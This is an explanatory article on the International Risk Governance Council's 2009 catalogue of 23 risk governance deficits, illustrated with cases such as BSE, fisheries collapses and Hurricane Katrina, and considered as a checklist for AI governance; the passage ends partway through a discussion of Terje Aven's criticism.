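# The IRGC's catalogue of risk governance deficits as a checklist for AI governance

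## What is the IRGC's list of risk governance deficits?

A risk governance deficit is a weakness in how an institution, or a whole society, assesses and manages a risk. In November 2009, the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent organisation in Geneva, published a list of 23 such weaknesses that it had seen recur across sectors and countries. The list makes up most of its report *Risk Governance Deficits*, which is written for managers in government and industry and illustrates every item with past cases, including mad cow disease, Hurricane Katrina and the subprime mortgage crisis. The items are not specific to any technology, so a regulator or a company can use them as a checklist in any field, including one as new as AI governance.

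### Origins and terms

In 2005 the IRGC published a white paper with a risk governance framework, a general method for handling a risk in five connected phases. When it later wrote recommendations on nanotechnology, bioenergy, critical infrastructure, and carbon capture and storage, it kept finding the same faults in organisations that had little else in common. The list of deficits complements the framework's description of a sound process by recording where real processes break down. Readers can use the list without knowing the framework, because the IRGC wrote the explanations for people who had never seen it.

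The IRGC (2008) announced the project in a short concept note that already listed all 23 deficits, four of them in slightly different words (A9, for instance, covered only mathematical models). The IRGC promised to illustrate each one. The report's cases therefore illustrate a list that predates the report. They can show that an item describes something real, but they are weak evidence that the list is complete.

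The IRGC published the report under its own name. Its Scientific and Technical Council, a group of mostly academic researchers chaired by Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, led the project. The council's members included John D. Graham of Indiana University and the sociologist Ortwin Renn of the University of Stuttgart. The reinsurer Swiss Re, the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the Center for Security Studies at the Swiss technical university ETH Zurich cooperated on the project.

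The IRGC uses "risk governance" to mean the identification, assessment, management and communication of risks, together with all the people, rules and customs that determine how information is shared and who makes decisions. Risk management is narrower and covers only the part where somebody acts. A "deficit" can be a deficiency, where some element of governance is lacking, such as a tsunami warning system on a coast that has none. It can also be a failure, where someone did not act or acted without success, as when a government bans an unsafe ingredient but sends no inspectors.

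The IRGC counts both too little action and too much as deficits. The harms it traces to deficits include lives and property lost because nobody acted in time, money wasted on over-reaction, and new technologies stifled by over-zealous regulation. Using the list therefore means checking for excessive responses as well as missing safeguards.

Deficits can occur in the governance of any risk, but the IRGC concentrates on systemic risks. In finance, the term usually means a risk to a whole market rather than to a few participants. The IRGC, following the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), extends it to risks that threaten any system society depends on, such as health, transport or energy, and that have effects beyond the place and sector where they began. One of its examples is SARS, a respiratory disease that spread to many countries and hurt trade and tourism as well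 as health.

Three properties make such risks hard to assess. Complexity means it is hard to trace which of many causes produces which effect. Uncertainty means nobody can state precisely how likely the harm is, or even what it would be. Ambiguity means the same findings support several interpretations. The risk of fire in a private house has little of any of these, and a rule requiring smoke detectors and sprinklers may be enough to manage it.

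### The 23 items

The IRGC sorts the deficits into Cluster A, on assessing and understanding risks, and Cluster B, on managing them.

| No. | Name | The failure |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Early warning systems | Missing, ignoring or exaggerating the first signs of a risk |
| A2 | Factual knowledge about risks | Knowing too little about a hazard, its likelihood or its effects |
| A3 | Perceptions of risk | Not knowing how people see the risk, and why |
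| A4 | Stakeholder involvement | Leaving relevant people out of the assessment |
| A5 | Evaluating the acceptability of the risk | Overlooking what makes a risk acceptable or unacceptable to society |
| A6 | Misrepresenting information about risk | Supplying biased, selective or incomplete information |
| A7 | Understanding complex systems | Overlooking how the parts of a system act on one another |
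| A8 | Recognising fundamental or rapid changes in systems | Noticing too late that the system has changed |
| A9 | The use of formal models | Trusting models too much or too little |
| A10 | Assessing potential surprises | Not imagining events outside the accepted way of thinking |
| B1 | Responding to early warnings | Doing too little or too much about a warning |
| B2 | Designing effective risk management strategies | Having no clear goal or plan, or pursuing one goal to the exclusion of others |
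| B3 | Considering a reasonable range of options | Settling on a favourite option without weighing the rest |
| B4 | Designing efficient and equitable policies | Wasting resources, or sharing costs and benefits unfairly |
| B5 | Implementing and enforcing decisions | Adopting a policy and not carrying it out |
| B6 | Anticipating side effects | Not foreseeing or watching for harm that the remedy does |
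| B7 | Reconciling time horizons | Letting short-term pressures govern a long-term risk |
| B8 | Balancing transparency and confidentiality | Disclosing too little or too much |
| B9 | Organisational capacity | Lacking the staff, money, skills or culture to manage the risk |
| B10 | Dealing with dispersed responsibilities | Several bodies failing to act together, or one body with conflicting duties |
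| B11 | Dealing with commons problems and externalities | Misunderstanding risks to shared resources and the tools they require |
| B12 | Managing conflicts of interests, beliefs, values and ideologies | Misreading a conflict between parties, above all whether negotiation can settle it |
| B13 | Acting in the face of the unexpected | Being too rigid to change course in a crisis |

Most of the deficits are named after a task, and the deficit is doing that task badly or not at all. Only A6 is named after the fault itself. Many older schemes treat communication as a separate stage, but the IRGC spread it over both clusters instead of giving it its own item, because it held that assessors and managers need to talk to the people concerned throughout the process.

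The split between the clusters matters because good assessment does not guarantee good management. Officials may assess a risk accurately and still do too little or too much about it, and when uncertainty is high, this may become clear only afterwards. Success at one management task also does not make up for failure at another. An agency that vigorously enforces a badly designed rule avoids deficit B5 but not B2, and still gets a poor result.

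Two charts near the end of the report, one for each cluster, regroup the deficits into basic elements of the process, goals of good governance and means of achieving those goals. For assessment, the basic elements are early warning and the two kinds of knowledge (A1 to A3). The goals are to judge acceptability, keep the information sound, understand the system and notice when it changes (A5 to A8). The means are involving stakeholders, using models and exploring surprises (A4, A9 and A10). For management, the basic elements are responding to a warning, setting a strategy, choosing among options and enforcing decisions (B1, B2, B3 and B5). The goals are to be efficient and equitable, control side effects, adopt a fitting time horizon, balance openness and secrecy, and care for shared resources (B4, B6, B7, B8 and B11). The means are organisational capacity, coordination, conflict handling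 and flexibility in a crisis (B9, B10, B12 and B13).

The distinction between means and goals is useful because a missing means calls for a different repair from a missed goal. An agency can fix a staff shortage by hiring, but it has no such direct way to produce equity. The IRGC admits that the sorting is open to interpretation, and that A10, B12 and B13 could go on either side. The chart also mislabels A6 as "misinterpretation" of information, when the item itself concerns misrepresentation. Misinterpretation is a mistake by whoever receives the information, while A6 is mainly about whoever supplies it, so the table of items is the safer guide.

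### Items that are easy to confuse

A1 and B1 both concern early warnings. A1 covers detection. A warning system can miss a real risk or raise a false alarm, and people learn to discount real warnings after repeated false alarms. B1 covers how managers respond once risk assessors have concluded from early signals that a risk is emerging. The warning may never reach the decision-makers. Experts may dispute it, since an early warning by definition comes before proof. Managers may also show what the IRGC calls an "unwillingness to know", because the warning threatens their plans.

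The line between A1 and B1 is not sharp, since A1 includes "ignoring" signals, and the IRGC puts the dismissed warnings about subprime mortgages there. As a workable test, the deficit is A1 if those responsible for assessing the risk had not accepted the signal, and B1 if they had but managers still did nothing or far too much.

Deficits A2 and A3 both involve gaps in the assessor's knowledge. A2 concerns how probable the harm is, who is exposed and how bad the damage would be. A3 concerns what citizens, business managers, interest groups and politicians believe about the hazard, and the values and interests behind those beliefs. These beliefs can differ from the scientific evidence; for example, consumers often judge chemical additives in food to be riskier than scientific assessments suggest, and pathogens in food to be less risky. Whether or not the public is right, A3 occurs when the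 assessor doesn't know what the public thinks or relies on a bad survey of it, which according to the IRGC can mislead a decision as much as a factual error can.

B10 and B12 both involve parties whose aims or efforts conflict. In B10, the problem is how responsibilities are divided. Several departments, companies or countries share a risk and fail to coordinate, or nobody is responsible for the whole, or a single body has conflicting duties. Clearer mandates may fix this. In B12, the parties want or believe different things, and reorganising will not change that. Compensation may settle a dispute over material interests, but it may not settle one over deep convictions. The risk manager has to find out which kind of dispute it is, because treating an irreconcilable conflict as negotiable is itself a deficit.

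Conflicts of interest in the everyday sense, where a decision-maker's duty clashes with some other stake, fall under both B10 and B12. The IRGC puts Britain's agriculture ministry, which had to promote farming and also protect food safety, under B10, and the Canadian government's defence of the asbestos industry against health concerns under B12. An evaluator who checks only B12, the item with "conflicts" in its name, would miss the ministry's conflict.

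The list has no item for poor framing, meaning a mistaken decision at the outset about what kind of problem a risk is. In 2008 the IRGC counted framing among the parts of risk governance, and its undated summary page, *Risk Governance Deficits*, also includes framing in the definition of a deficit. The 2009 definitions leave it out. The only remaining treatment is a passage under A4, where the IRGC observes that assessors settle the nature of the risk, the scope of the study, the types of data and the choice of experts early on, and suggests asking stakeholders at that point. This passage covers who has a say in the frame, but not the case where everyone involved shares a wrong frame, for which A10 is the nearest match.

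### How to use the list

The IRGC proposes that an organisation first use the list to evaluate the processes it takes part in, then decide which of them most need improvement. The IRGC deliberately left the ranking to each organisation, because a general order of importance could draw attention away from an item that matters a great deal in one sector but little elsewhere.

The IRGC also describes the list as neither exhaustive nor fixed. Items overlap, the governance of one risk often has several deficits at once, and a deficit in assessment can lead to another in management. For example, officials who lack the facts about a hazard (A2) will struggle to compare the options for dealing with it (B3). A count of deficits therefore means little, since five of them may come from one cause. One pass through the list is also not enough, because the IRGC describes finding and fixing deficits as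 a continuing process.

The IRGC twice offers the list as a "checklist", yet its summary of A10 warns that assessing risks is not a neat process that anyone can complete "by following a checklist". The two statements are compatible if the list is used to check whether an institution has the means to look for surprises. For example, the IRGC recommends bringing in unconventional thinkers from outside the established circles and then testing their ideas against what is known. An inspector can check whether an institution does this, but not whether the outsiders thought of the right thing. The IRGC cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer better known for his warnings about AI, on this bias of "not knowing what we do not know". A tick beside A10 is therefore less informative than a tick beside B5, where an inspector can observe whether people obey the rule.

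The list is also difficult to use as a tick-box exercise. Much of it depends on words like "adequate" and "reasonable", for which the IRGC sets no threshold. Several items (including A1, A9, B1 and B8) also describe errors in two opposite directions, so an organisation that corrects its over-reliance on models may begin to neglect them.

The IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2010), a policy brief to which Swiss Re and Oliver Wyman contributed content and money, shortened the report and kept all 23 items. It added one question for each item, except B4, which has one on efficiency and another on equity. Some questions are more precise than others. An organisation can use its files to answer the question for A9, "Are model inputs, assumptions and results regularly reviewed?" The only question for A6 is "Is this a controversial issue?", which does not cover whether anybody has distorted the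 evidence.

The brief's general recommendations are to act under uncertainty while using science to reduce it, to make room for both risk taking and caution, to revise rules as circumstances change, and to build trust through open communication. The IRGC suggests that an organisation start by discussing which deficits apply to its own risks, then let stakeholders help design the procedure before the whole organisation adopts it. It disclaims any "cookbook approach".

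The IRGC concedes that it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether a precaution worked. If no disaster follows, the risk may never have existed, and if one does, a sound measure may still have made it less likely or less severe. The IRGC therefore recommends recording near misses, sharing the record with organisations in similar situations, and judging a risk culture by whether its main parts, such as early warning and the analysis of unlikely but severe events, were working.

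## What do the report's historical cases show?

The IRGC attaches 47 short illustrations to its list of deficits, and 13 of them come from just three events: mad cow disease in Britain, the subprime mortgage crisis and Hurricane Katrina. The cases show well how one deficit leads to another, but they are much weaker evidence that the deficits caused the disasters.

### Mad cow disease in Britain

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. The likely cause is a misfolded protein, which spread because farmers gave cows feed containing meat and bone meal from carcasses. A cow can carry the disease for 30 months to eight years before it looks ill. People who eat infected beef can develop a fatal human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD).

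The IRGC's account of BSE begins in 1979, when the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended minimum processing standards for renderers, the firms that turn carcasses into meal. Margaret Thatcher's incoming government dropped the proposed rules and let the industry choose its own standards. The IRGC counts this as a failure to respond to an early warning (B1). This is the weakest step in the account, because the warning concerned disease in general, seven years before anyone diagnosed BSE, and the IRGC offers no evidence that the standards would have destroyed the BSE agent. It claims only that the decision "may have had an impact".

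The State Veterinary Service diagnosed BSE in late 1986 and for six months forbade anyone to share information about it. Outside scientists who asked for data were refused until at least 1990. The IRGC puts the secrecy under A6 (misrepresenting information) in its main text and under B8 (transparency and confidentiality) in its annex. Both fit, since the embargo slowed data collection on the epidemic and let ministers sound more certain than the science justified.

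By the end of 1987, the government's veterinary laboratory had concluded that feed could be the cause. The government passed a ban on feeding ruminant protein to ruminants on 14 June 1988, but delayed its start until 18 July to give the feed trade five weeks to clear its stocks. Thousands more animals caught the disease in those weeks (B5). Once in force, the ban cut the rate of infection by 80% almost at once. The IRGC attaches no deficit to the roughly half a year between the laboratory's conclusion and the ban, although at the same rate of infection far more animals would have caught the disease in that time.

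The agriculture ministry did not bring in the Department of Health until March 1988 (B10). By then its officials had already advised their minister to have sick cattle destroyed. An expert working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood repeated the advice in June, and compulsory slaughter began in August. In February 1989 the working party reported that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health, but added that the consequences would be very serious if this was wrong. Officials quoted the reassurance for years and paid little attention to the warning (A6). At the time, nobody knew enough about the disease to say whether people could catch it (A2).

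In November 1989 the government banned the cattle offal most likely to carry the infection from human food. The ban exempted tissues that were commercially valuable or hard to remove (B2), and inspectors who made unannounced visits in 1995 found 48% of abattoirs breaking the rules (B5). In 1990 a domestic cat developed a similar brain disease, probably from infected pet food. This suggested that BSE could cross between species, and the IRGC faults the government for taking no precautions in response (B1). Doctors identified the first human cases in the mid-1990s.

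The IRGC attributes much of the weak response to the ministry's double role of promoting farming and protecting food safety (B10), since almost any safety measure hurt the industry that the ministry was supposed to help. In 2000, Britain moved responsibility for food safety to a separate Food Standards Agency. However, the public inquiry that supplied most of the facts in the IRGC's case study judged the ministry less harshly. It concluded that the government had not lied, because it sincerely believed the risk to people was remote, and that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. These findings, which the IRGC leaves out, weaken the case that the double role was the root cause, although A6 could still apply because it also covers unintentional misrepresentation.

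The IRGC puts the government's costs from BSE at £4.4 billion by 2001 in its summary and at about £4.2 billion in its annex, which adds £1.15 billion in losses to industry. It counts 165 British deaths from vCJD by September 2009. The toll has risen little since then, reaching 178 with a death in 2016, so the IRGC's account of the human cost is still broadly accurate. The IRGC treats BSE almost entirely as a case of doing too little. Yet Britain also slaughtered 4.4 million cattle as a precaution, compared with about 180,000 that were infected, and the IRGC never considers whether that was too much.

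### Two fisheries

The northern cod off Newfoundland once supported one of the world's great fisheries. From the late 1960s to the late 1980s, the Canadian government used mathematical models to estimate the stock and set quotas. Later reassessments found that the estimates had been up to 100% too high, so there may have been only half as many fish as scientists thought. With an error of that size, a quota meant to take a fifth of the fish would take two fifths.

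The IRGC classifies the case as A9, the misuse of models, but over-reliance on a model explains only part of it. Two years before the collapse, the scientists became confident they had badly overestimated the stock. Managers chose to believe the offshore fleet, which was still optimistic, and set a quota twice as large as the scientists recommended. This was a failure to respond to a warning (B1), which a better model would not have prevented. Several fisheries scientists also doubt that anyone could have foreseen the collapse earlier with the data available. If they are right, the earlier deficit was partly a lack of knowledge (A2).

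The fishery closed in 1992. In 2009 the IRGC correctly cautioned that nobody could take a recovery in the near future for granted. Canada did not end its moratorium on commercial fishing until June 2024, and then set a small quota of 18,000 tonnes. Before that decision, government scientists had used a new assessment model to lower the threshold for calling the stock critically depleted. Part of the improvement in the stock's status therefore came from the new model rather than from an increase in fish, so A9 is still an open question for this fishery.

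North Sea herring had a better outcome, though only at the second attempt. In the 1960s the spawning stock fell rapidly and young fish made up 80% of some catches. Regulators did not act on these signs, the stock collapsed in 1975–76 and the fishery closed in 1978. When warning signs returned in 1995, regulators took drastic action quickly, and in 1997 the EU and Norway reached an agreement on managing the fishery. By 2003 the stock had recovered without even a temporary closure. (The IRGC's main text has the fishery reopening in 1981, while its annex has it reopening after 19 years. The earlier date must be the right one, or there would have been no fishery to protect in 1995.)

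According to the IRGC, early action succeeded because the fishing industry supported it. Fishermen remembered the first collapse. Perhaps more importantly, the fishery had few vessels and companies, and these had enough capital to benefit from long-term planning, which gave them a reason to leave fish for later years.

The herring case is the closest the 2009 report comes to a controlled comparison. Similar warnings arose twice in the same fishery, and the outcome differed when the response did. This supports B1 better than any of the disasters can. But it also suggests that a good response depends on conditions regulators may not control, such as the number of companies involved and the memory of an earlier collapse, which nobody has when facing a risk for the first time. Without those conditions, a clear warning may achieve nothing. In 1985, for example, scientists recommended that nobody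 fish for capelin in the Barents Sea the following year, but a Norwegian-Soviet commission set a quota for political reasons, and the fleet could not find enough fish to fill it.

### The subprime crisis and Hurricane Katrina

The subprime crisis began with American lenders selling mortgages to people who could not afford them. Banks packaged the loans into securities so complicated that investors could not judge the risk (A7) and trusted the rating agencies instead. The agencies relied on models that had not yet been tested in a recession or a slump in house prices (A9), and the sale of the securities outside organised markets hid the risk further (B8). There were also warnings (A1) from Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who told its chairman, Alan Greenspan, about abusive lending in 2000, and from *The Economist*, which wrote about the dangers of trading credit risk in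 2003. Such warnings are easy to pick out afterwards, and the IRGC does not look at how many other financial warnings of those years came to nothing. It concedes that few experts, if any, imagined a crisis of this size.

For years before Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans on 29 August 2005, emergency planners had ranked such a strike on the city among the worst disasters facing the United States. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) took five years to find money for a partial simulation, which left out the evacuation (B1). After the attacks of September 2001, the government had moved FEMA into a new department that concentrated on terrorism, and 15–20% of the agency's posts were vacant before the storm (B9). Federal responders waited for requests from state and local authorities that the disaster had already overwhelmed, while three federal commands competed with one another (B10).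 Many officials also thought the designation needed for a larger federal response was only for terrorist attacks, which delayed the designation until the day after landfall (B13).

The IRGC classifies Katrina both as a disaster that planners had foreseen (B1) and, in its annex, as one more extreme than anyone had imagined (A10). Both may be true, since people can expect a flood and still misjudge its scale, but the two classifications show how many items a well-documented disaster can be made to fit. Donald Moynihan, who wrote the case study, concluded that the impact was great mainly because of the size of the task, not human failures. This is surprising, because his summary also blames a flood protection system whose designers and builders put cost ahead of safety. If he is right, removing every deficit in the response would have reduced the losses but not prevented the disaster.

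### False alarms and over-reaction

Saccharin is the IRGC's clearest example of the opposite error. In the 1970s, three studies linked high doses of the sweetener to bladder cancer in rats. Canada banned it as a food additive, and the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to do the same, although Americans had no other sugar substitute at the time. After a public outcry, Congress suspended the ban to allow more research but required a warning label. The research found no consistent evidence of a higher cancer risk in people who used saccharin, and the way large doses cause cancer in rats is unlikely to matter at the doses people consume. In 2000, the United States took saccharin off its list of carcinogens and repealed the label requirement.

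The IRGC calls this an over-reaction, but regulators did not have the later studies when they acted. If the studies had confirmed the danger, the same ban would look like a prompt response to an early warning. The IRGC also gives no estimate of the harm the ban did. Its case of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is a stronger example of harm from a false alarm. Vaccination fell in Britain because of a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* that speculatively linked the vaccine to autism, and by 2008 enough children were susceptible for measles to spread continuously. The journal retracted the paper in 2010.

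Sometimes there is a way to avoid both errors. In 1975 doctors in Finland reported that 16 of 2,260 patients taking clozapine, an effective drug for schizophrenia, had developed a dangerous blood disorder, and that eight of them had died. The manufacturer withdrew the drug. Psychiatrists pressed for its return, and after new trials with close monitoring it came back on condition that patients have regular blood tests. With the tests, doctors could catch the disorder before it became fatal, so patients did not have to choose between taking the drug unmonitored and going without it.

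The Y2K bug is harder to classify. Many older computer systems might have misread dates after 31 December 1999, so governments and companies around the world checked and upgraded their systems. When the date came, no country had problems that the IRGC considers worth reporting. The IRGC leaves open whether the work had prevented them or there had been little to prevent. It does note that the preparations had other benefits. Some people credit the backup sites and contingency plans of 1999 with keeping New York's phone, subway and financial systems running on 11 September 2001. That is a reason to prefer precautions that are useful even if the feared event never happens, but it does not settle whether the alarm was justified. Comparing organisations that prepared thoroughly with those that did little might have helped answer that question, but the IRGC does not attempt this.

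The IRGC treats under-reaction and over-reaction evenly, but the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies on neglected hazards, suggest that under-reaction may be more common. Most are "false negatives", where warnings existed and nobody acted. The agency acknowledged that its first volume, from 2001, had neglected the opposite error, and the new volume includes a chapter on it by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. According to a review by The Nature Institute, a research organisation, they examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four, including saccharin, to be cases of regulation against a risk that did not exist. Many of the others turned out to be real risks, or risks about which scientists had not yet reached a conclusion.

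So the IRGC's leading example holds up, but most such accusations do not. Hansen and Tickner started from cases that somebody had called a false alarm, so four in 88 is the share of accusations that held up, not the share of precautions that were unnecessary. Their test also misses excessive responses to real risks, which the IRGC's covers. For example, a European directive on drinking water set one very low limit for every pesticide, although some were up to 1,000 times more toxic than others. Pesticides are dangerous, so this was not a false alarm, but it led companies to reject chemicals for the wrong reasons. An evaluator should look for both errors without assuming that they are equally likely.

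Some disputes about over-reaction to risk are disputes about values. The IRGC's case study of genetically modified crops criticises the EU for using scarce resources on unimportant risks. It also reports that others see the EU's rules as a victory for campaigners over large corporations. Evidence about the crops' safety cannot settle this disagreement if the objection is to corporate control of food.

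### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The IRGC admits that its diagnoses are partly subjective, and that it favoured cases where some consensus exists or where it could describe a range of opinions. Mostly, it picked well-known failures and looked back for what had gone wrong. This method can show that a deficit occurs in real institutions and how it might do harm, but not how often it leads to disaster, because it leaves out the institutions that had the same deficit and came to no harm.

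The case of Britain's agriculture ministry can't show whether it is dangerous for a regulator to both promote and police an industry. To find out, one would have to compare the rate of disasters among regulators with and without this double role. If one regulator in three had it, about a third of all regulatory disasters would involve such a regulator even if the role did no harm, and there would be plenty of examples to cite. The IRGC includes some successes, such as the herring, clozapine and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. But it chose these for their outcomes too, so they do not supply this comparison.

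Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Anyone reading about BSE today knows that the cat mattered, but an official in 1990 had to weigh it against the Southwood report and that year's other alarms, most of them now forgotten. A fairer test would begin with the warnings and follow each one to see whether it proved true. The sociologist Allan Mazur did something like this in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). He took 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from DDT to birth control pills, and looked for features that separated the true ones from the false ones at the outset, such as who raised the alarm and how the media covered it. His sample is small, and he too judged the warnings with decades of hindsight, but the sample includes both true and false warnings. The IRGC has no comparable sample for any of its 23 deficits.

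The problem of hindsight only partly applies to Canadian asbestos, because the dispute was still going on in 2009. Canada was then the world's second-largest exporter of asbestos, which causes lung cancer, and sold almost all of it to developing countries with little capacity to protect their workers. The industry employed fewer than 1,000 people, but they were in Quebec, where any party needed votes to win a majority government. Canada had repeatedly blocked a proposal to add chrysotile, the type it mined, to a UN convention that requires an importing country's informed consent before import. The IRGC presented this as an unresolved conflict of interests (B12) and quoted a description of the industry as "politically untouchable".

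Canada's asbestos mines ceased production in 2011, and in 2012 the federal government stopped opposing the listing of chrysotile. A national ban on asbestos, with a few exemptions, took effect at the end of 2018. The IRGC's criticism of Canadian policy has held up well, since Canada later adopted much the same view. The political obstacle was less permanent than it had seemed in 2009.

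## Who has used the list, for AI or otherwise, and what do critics say?

The list has had very little influence on writing about AI. No published study appears to check AI governance against all 23 deficits, and work on historical precedents for AI governance does not seem to use the list either. Even the IRGC did not use it when writing about algorithms in 2018 and deepfakes in 2019. The list has had a few real uses outside AI, including in a paper on natural disasters for the United Nations. In the main academic criticism, the Norwegian risk scientist Terje Aven disputes how the IRGC understands risk and uncertainty. This criticism is a bigger problem for AI than for most of the risks in the 2009 report.

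### The IRGC's own work on AI

In July 2018 the IRGC invited 30 people from data science, regulation, industry and insurance to a workshop on algorithms that make decisions. The resulting report, *The Governance of Decision-Making Algorithms* (2018), concentrates on systems that learn their rules from data. One question on the workshop's agenda was what "immediate and long-term governance deficits" such algorithms have. This is the closest the IRGC came to applying the list to AI, but it organised the report around other headings, such as the accuracy of the method and the degree of human control, and the bibliography omits the 2009 report.

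The people involved almost certainly knew about the list. Granger Morgan, who chaired the council behind it, commented on the draft, and Marie-Valentine Florin, who had used the list in the paper for the UN, helped write and edit the text.

The report draws on the workshop discussion and existing literature and contains no new data. The IRGC concluded that nobody quite knew how to test algorithms that keep learning, and that their errors need to be compared with those of human decision-makers, who are also biased and fallible. It preferred rules that adapt as the technology changes to a one-time decision such as a moratorium, but urged great care where the damage could be irreversible. One of its examples is SKYNET, a system proposed to the US National Security Agency for finding terrorist couriers from phone data. A false-alarm rate of 0.008% would wrongly flag about 4,400 people in a pool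 of 55 million. The IRGC did not file this example under A1, which covers false alarms, although a reader could, so it does not count as an application of the list.

The report on deepfakes (images, video, audio or text fabricated with machine learning) followed a second workshop in September 2019. *Forged Authenticity* (Collins, 2019) ranked the risks by how severe the harm is, how widely it spreads and how well the victim can withstand it. On this basis, the most urgent cases are intense harm to individuals, such as fake pornography, and the gradual loss of trust across a society. Many companies could probably cope by adapting their existing practices. Insurers, for example, have long experience of fraudulent claims.

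The evidence was thin, as expected for a technology that had surfaced only two years earlier. It included a count of 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic, along with news reports and hypothetical cases from the workshop. Collins therefore recommended that police forces and insurers note whether the incidents they already record involved a deepfake, and that each country choose one body to collect the results.

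Collins hoped that general principles for governing the risks of emerging technology could be worked out, and suggested starting from the IRGC's guidelines of 2015 and 2018, but did not mention the 2009 list. The IRGC's *Risk governance and the rise of deepfakes* (2021) reused Collins's table of impacts. One likely reason for leaving out the list is that it works best on an institution with a record to examine, and few institutions had yet done much about deepfakes. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the IRGC also counts missing institutions and safeguards as deficits.

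The 2009 report's only link to early writing on AI risk is a citation of Eliezer Yudkowsky under A10. It cites his 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* on cognitive biases that affect people's judgement of global risks. Yudkowsky also wrote a chapter on AI for that book, but the report doesn't cite it, so the citation is not evidence that the IRGC had AI in mind when it drew up the list.

### Other writing on AI governance

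Many recent works on AI use the term "risk governance", but often in a narrower sense than the IRGC does. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats it as one of four components of risk management, covering who makes decisions and who answers for them, whereas the IRGC treats risk management as one part of risk governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also uses the term for a company's internal arrangements, such as risk committees, audits and board oversight. These criteria overlap with B9 (organisational capacity) and B10 (dispersed responsibilities). They would not reveal a commons problem (B11), where the combined result of companies' actions is dangerous even though each company is well run.

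Other authors use the term "risk governance" more broadly. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships from a risk governance perspective* (2020) considers the role of different social groups in decisions about crewless ships. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, describes the EU's AI Act as part of a long trend towards risk governance, and argues that the way such policies construct and calculate risks reproduces existing inequalities. The IRGC's list only partly covers this complaint. Item B4 deals with policies that share costs and benefits unfairly, but Fry's objection starts earlier, with the choice of what to count as a risk, and the list has no item for how risks are framed.

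Two works from 2026 are closer to the list in purpose. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses its own indicators to assess how ready the world is to govern AI. These indicators are capabilities to build, such as independent verification and joint exercises between countries, rather than failures to look for, as in the IRGC's list. The assessment links these capabilities to the risks they would help with.

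*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts can revise their answers after seeing those of the group. The 272 participants rated "governance failure" as a separate risk from AI. One anonymous expert called it a direct cause of other harms, especially through racing between developers and unsafe deployment. If so, adding its probability to those of the other risks would count some of the same harm twice. The IRGC avoids this problem because it treats a deficit as a fault in how people handle a risk, not as a further risk.

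None of these works applies the 23 deficits. Anyone who does so for AI has no earlier diagnosis to compare with their own.

### Uses outside AI

The most detailed use of the list outside AI is in *Risk Governance* (Florin and Xu, 2014), a paper for the UN's 2015 global assessment of disaster risk. Florin was the IRGC's managing director, so the paper is not an independent test of the list. It reprints both charts of deficits and proposes eleven conditions for success in managing disasters. Some of these conditions are deficits in reverse. For example, involving stakeholders is the opposite of A4, and transparency about goals is close to B8.

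Florin and Xu discuss only two deficits by number, A10 (assessing potential surprises) and B13 (acting in the face of the unexpected), both under the last condition, preparing for the worst case. They argue that no warning system or assessment can rule out surprises, so managers need the authority to move resources in a crisis, and systems need spare capacity to give managers time. Their example is the Y2K bug, which the IRGC had already used in 2009.

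Florin and Xu drew their eleven conditions from both the list and a 2010 IRGC report about how risks emerge. They used the report particularly for their advice on safety margins and on perverse incentives, which reward people for behaviour that increases risk. Neither subject has its own item among the 23 deficits. The Thai government, for example, created a perverse incentive when it offered companies around Bangkok three years without corporate tax and half the usual import duty on machinery. Much of the investment went into former rice paddies on floodplains, which flooded in 2011. An evaluator could call this an unforeseen side effect (B6), but nothing in the list would prompt them to ask who gains from taking the risk. Florin and Xu also warn that a "checklist mentality" can create perverse incentives, because people work to meet the indicators and stop adapting their goals to the circumstances.

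Their case from the Mexican state of Tabasco looks like a success for this kind of thinking. Floods there in 2007 caused losses equal to 30% of the state's GDP. Mexico's national disaster fund, FONDEN, then paid for studies of the region's hydrology, urban development and land use, which led to a programme of investment in reducing the risk. More rain fell in 2010 than in 2007, but the losses were only a fifth as large. (The text dates the second flood to 2010, although the caption of the accompanying chart says 2009.)

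However, Florin and Xu took the case from an earlier UN report to illustrate public investment, and they do not say which deficits Mexico had before 2007 or which it repaired. The two floods are also hard to compare, because total rainfall does not show where the water went or how quickly it arrived, and the first flood may have destroyed some of the most vulnerable property, leaving less to lose in the second. Tabasco is a reason to think that investment in prevention can pay off, but it is weak evidence that the list is good at finding faults.

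After the Oslo terror attacks of 2011, the independent Gjørv commission identified several deficits in Norway's response and preparedness. In *Risk governance deficits revealed by the Oslo terror attacks*, Norwegian researchers (Nilsen, Almklov and colleagues, 2015) treated these failures as problems of risk governance. More than four years after the attacks, a follow-up, *Moving forward or back*, examined how far the government had come since the commission's report. The researchers had previously used the IRGC's wider framework to organise the deficits the investigations had found.

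This is a sensible way to use the IRGC's ideas. The investigators had powers and evidence that an outside evaluator would lack, and the framework gave the researchers a way to sort their findings and return to them later. But the approach still starts from a disaster, so the problem of hindsight remains.

### Aven's criticism

In "On risk governance deficits" (*Safety Science*, 2011), Terje Aven of the University of Stavanger considered the IRGC's report a useful contribution but found weaknesses in its treatment of risk and uncertainty. These concepts are basic to Cluster A in particular, since someone who is unclear about what a risk is will also be unclear about what it means to assess one badly.

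The difference between the two sides is visible in their definitions, which *Risk governance and risk based regulation* (2019) lists together. For the IRGC in 2005, a risk was an uncertain, generally adverse, consequence of an event or activity. For Aven and Ortwin Renn in 2010, it was uncertainty about the severity of the consequences. (Renn also sat on the IRGC council that led the deficits project, so this was not simply a quarrel between the IRGC and an outsider.)

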